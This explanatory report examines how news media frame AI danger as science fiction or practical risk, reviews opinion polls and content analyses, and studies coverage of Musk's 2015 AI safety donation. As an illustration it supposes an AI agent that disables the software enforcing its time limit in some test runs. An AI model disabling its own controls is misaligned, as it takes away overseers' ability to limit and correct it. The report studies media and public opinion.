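# AI danger as science fiction or real risk: how the press and the public see it, and what coverage of AI safety funding changes

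## Two ways of reporting AI danger, and how their effects are measured

Since the mid-2010s, news organisations have presented the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some stories treat it as a film plot, with killer robots, a machine uprising or the end of the world. Others treat it as a practical problem: nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable system will do what its makers intend, but research, testing or law might lower the risk. The choice may matter because public opinion can affect which laws politicians pass and which research gets funded. It is hard to establish whether news stories change opinion on AI, because many of the figures that newspapers print on the subject come from methods that cannot show cause and effect.

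### The two frames

Media researchers call such a choice a frame. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses the political scientist Robert Entman's 1993 definition. To frame an issue is to pick out some aspects of it and make them prominent, so that the text favours a certain account of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. The frame is the perspective from which the writer presents an article's subject, or topic, and one article can contain several topics and several frames.

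The science-fiction frame presents AI danger through films, robots or apocalypse, whether in jest or in earnest. The real-risk frame presents it as a practical problem with causes, evidence and possible remedies. Suppose that a laboratory gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a long job with a time limit, and that in 3 of 100 trial runs the agent disables the software that enforces the limit. One newspaper might print this headline:

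> Rise of the machines: rogue AI fights off its human masters

Another might print this:

> AI agent disabled its own time limit in 3 of 100 tests, laboratory reports

The "rogue AI" headline presents a hostile machine with no cause or remedy, while the "3 of 100" headline describes a product that failed a test at a known rate. Such a failure suggests further tests, a repair, or perhaps a rule about what companies may release.

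An article's frame does not show whether its claims are accurate. An article illustrated with a still from *The Terminator* may give the 3-in-100 figure correctly and explain how the test worked, while one without science-fiction imagery may claim that AI systems now resist human control, which one laboratory's test of one agent cannot support. Actual coverage often mixes the two frames. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an October 2026 poll, consists mostly of percentages on regulation, jobs and competition with China. It also describes AI that escapes human control as "once the stuff of science fiction", and quotes a Minnesota truck driver who worries chiefly about losing his job to self-driving trucks but also mentions *Terminator*.

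A framing effect is a change in people's opinions or answers that the frame causes. A simple version occurs in polls when the wording of a question changes the answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2005, when 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist such patients "in committing suicide", though both wordings describe the same act. The two newspaper frames usually differ by more than wording, because a real-risk story tends to include information, such as a failure rate or a proposed remedy, that a science-fiction story leaves out. If their readers come away with different views, either the presentation or the information could be the reason. To find out which, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same in both texts.

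### AI safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliable and controllable, and on measuring the dangers they pose. Some researchers look for training methods that keep a system following its instructions in new situations. Others study how models work internally, or test whether they could help someone break into a computer network. Philanthropies fund part of this work through grants to universities and non-profit groups. A large one is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly directs the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI companies employ their own safety teams, and governments fund academic research and public institutes that test models. Individual donors also contribute, including Elon Musk, whose gift in January 2015 drew press coverage to the field. Each kind of funder has interests that a reporter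 might ask about, most obviously a company that sells the systems its safety team studies.

### Content analysis

Researchers measure how often newspapers use a frame through content analysis, in which they sort a sample of articles by fixed rules. Chuan and colleagues searched five US newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018, found 2,485 articles and drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to each paper's and each year's share. Three graduate students recorded the topics, risks, benefits and tone of every article in the sample. To check that the results depended little on personal judgment, the researchers compared the students' coding of 40 of the articles and reported an average agreement score of 0.8.

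Business was the main topic of 143 articles, compared with 34 for threats from AI and 15 for science fiction. When journalists mentioned a threat to human existence, they were vaguer about it than about job losses, privacy or misuse. These counts don't fit many computer scientists' complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford compared that complaint with the research and found coverage generally positive and led by industry. In one British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT and may not describe coverage in 2026 well.

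Counting articles cannot reveal what they did to anyone. Chuan and colleagues state that they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion.

### Opinion polls

A poll of a representative sample estimates how a whole population would answer at one time, and repeating the poll can track change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

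It is hard to tell from a national trend why opinion changed, because there is no comparison group that missed the news. When YouGov (2023) found a jump in the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction, the pollster pointed to newspaper headlines about extinction warnings. That explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT and similar programs had caught the public's attention in the same period, so people may have changed their minds because of the headlines, the programs, or what their friends thought of either.

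Figures from different survey questions do not show a trend. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University found 80% of Americans at least somewhat worried about AI, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). About a week later, 47% ticked "concerned" in a survey by YouGov (2026). Worry did not fall that far in a week. YouGov had asked a different question, letting people tick as many feelings as they liked from a list, and 54% ticked "cautious". Pew's 52% comes from a third format, which asks respondents to weigh concern against excitement.

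### Before-and-after tests

A before-and-after test asks people the same questions before and after they read an article, watch a film or hear a talk. Researchers ran one in March 2026 at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched both sets of answers for 89 attendees. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee put the probability of existential risk from advanced AI (human extinction or a severe and lasting loss of human power) at 70% after the event.

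Matching each person's answers ensures that a change does not come from different people taking part, as it could with two separate polls. Without a comparison group, though, nobody knows how the answers would have changed anyway. People asked a question a second time have had time to think about it and may guess what the organisers hope to hear. The audience also chose to attend, so its 70% is a poor guide to what the public, or even people at Harvard, believe.

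### Survey experiments and random assignment

Suppose a researcher compares people who read alarming stories about AI with people who do not, and finds the readers more worried. The stories may have worried them, but it is just as possible that people who were already worried sought out the stories. Random assignment removes this ambiguity. If chance alone decides who reads which text, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the texts.

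Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but as little as possible in style.

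The existential-risk headlines seem to have had a real but small effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing such risks. They raised ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the third study found a rise of 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

The meaning of such a difference depends on what the control group reads. If it reads nothing, some of the effect may come from reading about AI at all, whatever the angle. Hoes and Gilardi's other two headline groups partly check for this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the baseline group instead read a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, while the other groups read one of three warnings.

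Even a well-run survey experiment is artificial. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and showed them five headlines on one theme in a row, which few people would see otherwise. The method also measures effects on individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiment's results leave open how existential-risk stories affect institutions' agendas, their funding and the attention of regulators.

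### Prompted and unprompted concern

Prompted concern is worry that people state when a question names the danger, while unprompted concern is worry that they bring up themselves. Levels of the two can differ widely on any subject. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked Americans which single issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was listed as an option, 58% chose it, compared with 35% who named it when they had to answer in their own words.

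In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked it. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% writing it down unaided and 38% choosing it from YouGov's list, perhaps because most people filled all three blanks on the open form but ticked only about two items on the list. Rethink Priorities speculates that AI may not occur to people as a danger until they see it in print, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Such embarrassment would make sense if people knew the idea mainly from films, though the survey did not test this.

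Questions that ask about AI alone tend to give higher figures. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans picked robots or AI from a list of extinction causes, while 55% picked nuclear war. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in October 2026, when ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans to rate various risks from the growth of AI. Fourteen months of news separate the two polls, so the question format explains only an unknown part of the gap.

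Unprompted concern has also risen. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, has asked samples of 300 Americans an open question much like Rethink Priorities'. The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The group calls its method rough and places little weight on the 34% alone. It suspects that media attention helped to cause the latest rise, but this inference has the same weakness as the similar one YouGov drew in 2023.

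Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Gallup (2026) measures it with an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can be very concerned about an issue that has low salience. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in the title overstates this result, since a voter may care about AI and still rank two other issues above it.

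### Concern, rules and money

Reports on public opinion often treat as one three different outcomes that coverage might change. Concern about AI is a feeling or belief about danger. Support for rules, or for a pause in development, is a view on what governments should do. Support for funding safety research is a view on how to spend taxpayers' money or one's own.

Concern about AI does not determine which policies people support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet very few wanted to stop development completely. They preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States needed AI to compete. People can also support rules without fearing extinction. In the AP poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control,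 and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, an earlier report on the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, Otto thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely, although people who named AI as a danger often backed a government-mandated pause.

Surveys need to measure support for research funding separately from concern about AI. Someone who is very worried may think research is futile and want a ban, while someone with little worry may see research as an inexpensive precaution. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes across their three studies, including support for AI governance and policies and signing a petition for responsible AI development. They don't list support for funding safety research, so it can't be inferred from their results on concern.

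The answers would also depend on whether the question mentioned the downsides. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A pollster will probably find more support for government funding of AI safety research if the question leaves out the sum and what the government would cut to pay for it. Promises to donate need even more caution because, as Pew's guide warns, people may overstate their charitable giving.

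## Elon Musk's ten million dollars for AI safety research, January 2015

On 15 January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Reporters could treat AI danger as a real risk, since the story involved a research programme with a budget and an application form, or as science fiction, since the famous donor had said that AI might end civilisation.

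### The conference and the open letter

Musk gave the money to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston that works to reduce existential risks. The institute had held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's words without permission, so that people would talk candidly. Roughly 70 researchers came. Musk also attended, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

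Shortly afterwards the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, the first drafters were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Daniel Dewey of Oxford. The letter is calm in tone. It describes the potential benefits of AI as huge and recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention extinction. The signatories came to include Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

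Much of the coverage was less calm. *Rise of the Machines* (Littman, 2015) quoted one headline, "Artificial Intelligence Experts Pledge to Protect Humanity from Machines". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the BBC and the technology site CNET for reporting on the letter without quoting anyone who helped write it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He was more concerned about systems that reach the goals people give them in unanticipated ways.

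The magazine's article had played down the institute's interest in superintelligence, although a research document attached to the letter had a section on the subject. When Musk announced his gift later the same week, the writer added an update conceding that he had either underplayed that interest or underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". The alarming headlines misdescribed the letter, but they reflected a real concern of some of the people behind it.

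### The pledge and the grants

Musk gave two reasons for the gift. In the institute's announcement, he said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. In a video, he said that some possible outcomes were so severe that civilisation might not recover. Press reports about the end of the world therefore had a basis in his own remarks, though the money was for academic grants.

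The institute opened applications on 22 January, as Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) had announced. It planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, followed the competition, concluded by about May that the institute would have to turn down promising proposals, and contributed $1,186,000. The grant also solved the problem of paying for projects that lasted only one or two years, which was hard because Musk's money had to go out in equal parts over three years.

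On 1 July the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. It kept Musk's remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.

### Seven headlines about the gift

One simple way to code reports of Musk's gift is to count a text as containing science fiction if it refers to a science-fiction story, to robots that attack or take over, or to an apocalypse. Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us* counts because its headline continues "from an evil robot takeover". That headline also implies a cause (the robots are evil) and a remedy (Musk's money), two of the elements in Entman's definition of a frame. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), a post on the robotics site Robohub, does not count because it used no such imagery. A text without this imagery does not automatically use the real-risk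 frame, however, since the Robohub headline mentions no danger.

The table shows the rule applied to those two reports and five others, from The Christian Science Monitor (2015), the car site Jalopnik (2015), Business Insider (2015), the games magazine The Escapist and the gadget site Ubergizmo. The Business Insider and Ubergizmo headlines are coded from the words in the articles' web addresses.

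| Outlet | Headline | Science fiction in headline? | Science fiction in article? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | "Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising" | Yes | Yes (Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics) |
| Quartz | "Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us from an evil robot takeover" | Yes | Yes (*Terminator*) |
| Jalopnik | "Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You" | Yes | Yes (murderous robots) |
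| Business Insider | "... Killer Robots From Taking Over The World" | Yes | No |
| The Escapist | "Elon Musk Fears the Robot Apocalypse, Donates $10 Million to Stop it" | Yes | Yes (robot apocalypse) |
| Robohub (Siegel) | "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial" | No | No |
| Ubergizmo | Plain report of the donation | No | Yes (*Terminator*, Skynet) |

Five of the seven headlines contain science fiction, and so do five of the seven articles, though not the same five. The main difference is that all seven articles also told readers the money would pay for research. Jalopnik opened with a robot kicking someone's head across a room, then explained the grant programme and quoted the institute at length. It gave 22 January as the closing date for applications, but that was the opening date. The Escapist admitted that its headline was dark comedy and quoted Russell on why safety is part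 of AI research. Quartz moved from *Terminator* to the ethics of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs.

The count can depend heavily on the rule used. Below its "robot uprising" headline, the Christian Science Monitor explained how a machine might carry out a request in a way nobody wanted. It mentioned Asimov's fictional laws only to say that they might not prevent this, so a rule that counted only films and violent robots would have put a "no" in the last column. Ubergizmo did the reverse, putting a plain headline above an article that warned of AI "going full Skynet", a reference to the machine network in the *Terminator* films.

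Seven hand-picked reports are weak evidence about the press as a whole. Striking headlines are easier to find and remember, so this set probably contains too many of them. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), on the institute's website, lists selected coverage from eight outlets, including *Wired*, TechCrunch and Fast Company. Only one of the eight, The Christian Science Monitor, is in the table. With only seven reports, replacing one could change the share of robot headlines by 14 percentage points. Estimating that share for the press as a whole would take a random sample of all the reports on the gift, like the one Chuan and colleagues drew from American newspapers.

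### What the money paid for

The institute announced its grants in the week that the film *Terminator Genisys* opened, and Tegmark objected to comparisons with it. He said the danger with the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen "but that it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The trade site Electronic Specifier printed that remark, along with much of the institute's press release, under the headline "Elon Musk saves mankind from evil AI". Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, followed Tegmark's lead and told readers of *Fortune* that the disasters in question weren't "the typical Hollywood fare" and were more practical.

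Many of the projects were indeed far from Hollywood. The grant list in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes these:

- Peter Asaro planned to study who is legally responsible when a machine that acts without supervision harms someone. Vanian's example was a robot that runs a red light: who should get the ticket?
- Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, wanted AI systems to detect situations that their designers had not anticipated, and then to act cautiously and ask a person for help.
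- Owain Evans worked on software that learns what people want by watching what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people always choose well, so a program might conclude from a student's procrastination that the student didn't want to finish the essay. Evans wanted to allow for such lapses.
- Heather Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", with a grant of $136,000.

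Roff's project is the closest to the "killer robots" of the headlines. That phrase makes coding by keyword difficult, because campaigners use it for weapons that would choose their own targets, which governments can ban or regulate. A headline about "killer robots" may therefore refer to a policy dispute rather than a film.

Vanian's description leaves out part of the programme, though. The largest grant, $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*. In *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report carried by the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom said that the centre would concentrate on long-term impacts, including systems that exceed human abilities in most areas. Another grantee, Seth Baum, proposed to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimate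 how likely each was. Readers who saw only the practical examples would not have learned that some of the money was for studying the possibility that the headlines joked about.

### Replies from researchers and sceptics

The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overpopulation might then be a terrible problem, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. Ng saw no path from the software of the day to anything that could "turn evil", and thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more text than any person could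 read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He considered job losses a bigger worry.

Ng used the comparison to argue that the danger is remote and that there is no useful way to work on it now. The second claim is weaker against the programme Musk paid for, because Dietterich's and Evans's projects dealt with weaknesses in existing methods and would have been worth doing even if superintelligence never came. The comparison is a stronger objection to Bostrom's centre, where the value of the work depended on machines that did not exist and that Ng thought might be centuries away. When Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

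Russell, who sat on the institute's board and received one of its grants, argued that a machine can be dangerous without turning evil. TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), a reprint from the *New York Times*, quotes him on a thought experiment about a program that makes paper clips and pursues that goal at any cost to people. He said the program lacks "a background value structure" and that it is a mistake to think "that there is only a threat if there is consciousness". On this view, the films mislead people about the cause of the danger because they show a machine that becomes conscious and hates its makers, when the likelier fault is a badly specified goal.

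Other researchers thought the whole subject overblown. Littman, an AI researcher, called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". At the end of January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked LeCun, Bengio and the founders of Vicarious, an AI company in which Musk had invested, about the question and concluded that such researchers gave superintelligence a low priority. All of them signed the letter. A signature evidently meant support for research on reliable AI and did not show that the signer feared extinction.

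A year after the gift, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The mock prize, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, is for what ITIF regards as the worst anti-technology ideas. The alarmists won with 27% of a public vote among ten nominees, and advocates of a ban on killer robots were nominated separately (ITIF, 2016). The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten the public and politicians and would probably reduce support for AI research. He offered no evidence that they had done so, and conceded that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research, including safety research, as Musk.

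### Effects on the field

The most detailed assessment of the grants is *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, which had helped to fund the programme. Dewey, one of the two staff members whose judgments it reports, had helped the institute to run the competition, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Despite these ties, the review is cautious. By the institute's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition.

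Some of this work might have been done without the gift. Eight grants went to people or groups within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the grants. It had also grown more concerned about applicants who describe their existing research as safety work to win a grant. Many of the three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers the gift drew into the field.

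More money for AI safety followed Musk's donation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards a new centre at Berkeley under Russell, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported. The Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, also contributed. An interviewer for IEEE Spectrum later told Tegmark that others had "followed suit" after Musk, and Tegmark agreed. But Tegmark was a participant, and the order of events doesn't show that Musk's donation led to the later ones. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and might have funded Russell without Musk's example.

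A somewhat better-supported link to public money involves the open letter rather than the gift. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to the institute's in one of the science foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a connection with a military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence.

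Participants later recalled motives that the dated documents cannot confirm. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls that the conference was meant to move the conversation "from worrying to working" and describes the announcement of Musk's donation as its climax. The public announcement came ten days after the conference ended, so he may mean something Musk told the participants privately. The institute's July press release attributed the gift to the agreement among researchers who signed the letter. That may be part of the reason, but Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat" at an MIT symposium before any of them signed.

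The effect of the coverage is harder to judge than the effect of the money. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles described safety concerns somewhat more accurately and treated the people who held them with more sympathy. It had not counted articles, and it did not know how large the shift was or whether the grants had contributed. Alarming headlines continued. MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) complained about a *Newsweek* headline that said AI "Could Wipe Us Out".

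The jokes and the Luddite Award show that the field faced ridicule, but not whether the ridicule deterred anyone. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew from the grant competition between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets and the long application contributed, and did not mention embarrassment. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, describes a young researcher in Zürich who had entered AI "unequivocally excited". Over two years, warnings from economists, philosophers and the mass media made him hesitant about where the field was heading.

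## Science fiction in news reports, and what fiction does to opinion

Five of the seven headlines about Musk's gift contained science fiction, but those seven were not a random sample. Researchers who sampled AI news more systematically found much less science fiction. They disagree about whether coverage is mainly favourable or alarming, largely because they counted different things in different newspapers. In experiments, phrases such as "killer robots" and pictures of film villains have had little or no effect on people's opinions.

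### Content analyses of AI news

Chuan and colleagues classed 15 articles, 4% of their American newspaper sample, as mainly about science fiction. Seven of these mentioned risks but no benefits, compared with 15 of the 143 articles on business. Across all topics, 211 articles mentioned a benefit and 190 mentioned a risk. The most common risks were shortcomings of the technology, job losses and threats to privacy. Almost two-thirds of the articles cited someone from a company, while fewer than a third cited a scientist.

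An article can compare a military drone to the Terminator and still be mainly about defence policy, so a count of main topics misses some science fiction. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, also counted passing references. The sample was a random tenth of items from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and consisted of 58 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today* and six CNN segments. Nine of the 64 items (14%) referred to fictional AI. The Terminator typically appeared in articles about autonomous weapons. HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appeared in articles about machines that sound or think like people. One of the nine was a cheerful piece about a program that recommends films.

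Most of the sample in Obozintsev's thesis was favourable to AI, although the thesis opens with alarmist headlines such as CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords". Obozintsev coded eight frames, and one item could have several. The "social progress" frame, which presents a technology as improving people's lives, appeared in 43 items (67%, though the thesis prints 57%). The "Pandora's box" frame, which presents it as getting out of control and leading to disaster, appeared in 21 (33%). A second person coded a fifth of the items and agreed with Obozintsev on more than 80% of them, but the Pandora's box figure is shaky because a measure that corrects for chance agreement was low for this frame.

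Later researchers could cover far more articles by having a language model classify them. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, summarised each one and sorted the summaries into categories. Of these, 50.6% reported societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% reported legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations. Existential risks, a category covering human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that acts against human interests, appeared in 7.24%.

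The 7.24% is a share of the articles that reported harms. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. The figure is approximate, because when the researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with 1,060 hand-sorted summaries, they judged that the model had put about 15% in an irrelevant category. It also does not measure use of the science-fiction frame, because an article about extinction may explain a laboratory test or joke about Skynet.

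A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared news coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period and found that national priorities differed. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles that reported a harm, but in 25% of Israeli ones. The share that reported malicious use of AI, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia.

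In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both wrote about AI system safety, but they tended to mean different things by it. Left-leaning outlets described systems that were not good enough, such as a chatbot with safeguards that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that might be too capable and could escape control or wipe out humanity. In the 27-country figures, existential risks also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets, in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Americans' choice of newspaper may therefore affect which kind of AI danger they read about, as well as how much.

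*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines newspaper coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and articles that used it usually criticised the idea as unrealistic.

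| Study | Sample | Period | Who coded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obozintsev | 64 items from three US newspapers and CNN | 2007–2017 | One researcher, with a second coding a fifth | Social progress frame in 67%, Pandora's box in 33% |
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles from five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | Three students | Science fiction the main topic of 4% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from three US newspapers | July 2021–June 2022 | Three students | Benefits more prominent in 46%, costs in 37% |
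| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harms | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, compared with 1,060 hand-coded summaries | Existential risks in 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harms | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, compared with 300 hand-coded summaries | Priorities differ by country and by politics |

### Why the studies disagree

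The choice of newspapers can reverse a study's result. The *Wall Street Journal*, a business paper, supplied almost half the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample, and benefits were more prominent than costs in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles. The *Washington Post* emphasised costs in 50% of its articles and benefits in 29%. Without the *Journal*, costs would have been more prominent in 46% of the articles and benefits in 34%, so the same coding would have supported the opposite conclusion about the American press.

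Coverage differs even more depending on whom journalists quote. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with such a stake. University researchers also had a stake if they had built the system. This doesn't prove that sources change a journalist's view, because a journalist writing about a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will call someone else. But the difference helps explain why coverage can be both led by industry and favourable.

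Chuan and colleagues found few negative articles about AI before 2015, when newspapers published little on the subject, and a marked increase in them in 2018. Ethics came up in 8% of articles in 2017 and 27% in 2018. By 2021–22 the typical complaint was that AI had disappointed. For example, journalists wrote that IBM's Watson, once famous for winning a television quiz, had not lived up to its promises. Then ChatGPT brought a surge of articles.

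After that surge, researchers could no longer read everything. Vicsek and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that most analyses of news after ChatGPT looked only at headlines or parts of articles. Some found more emphasis on risk than before, while a preprint argued that positive coverage still dominated. Headlines may give a more alarming impression than the articles below them, as the *Christian Science Monitor*'s "robot uprising" headline did in 2015.

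Finally, an article can be negative about AI without being alarmist. More than half the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded mentioned that AI didn't work well enough. A journalist who calls a chatbot clumsy isn't warning of a machine takeover, and may make one seem less likely. Researchers who count every criticism as alarm will therefore find an alarmist press, even though the same newspapers rarely warn of extinction. The six-country study has a similar problem. Its AI system safety category contained about 20% of the American articles that reported harms, but the category covers both unreliable chatbots and the end of humanity.

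Some coverage fits neither the complaint about hype nor the one about killer robots. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. These comparisons are serious but not fictional. A comparison to nuclear weapons may make readers think of a mushroom cloud or of treaties and inspections, so counting words couldn't show which frame the journalist had used. Magalhães still criticised the papers for presenting AI as inevitable and giving too little space to people who resist it.

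In the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, the design researcher Maggie Mustaklem argues that newsrooms should stop illustrating AI with eerie humanoid robots and blue backgrounds covered in code. The interviewer admits to having used such pictures because AI is hard to show except in photographs of screens. Such robot pictures may be less common than their critics think. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, an analysis of 818 images from six German print outlets in 2019 and 2022–23, found that people were the dominant subject and that there was no significant mismatch between the pictures and the articles.

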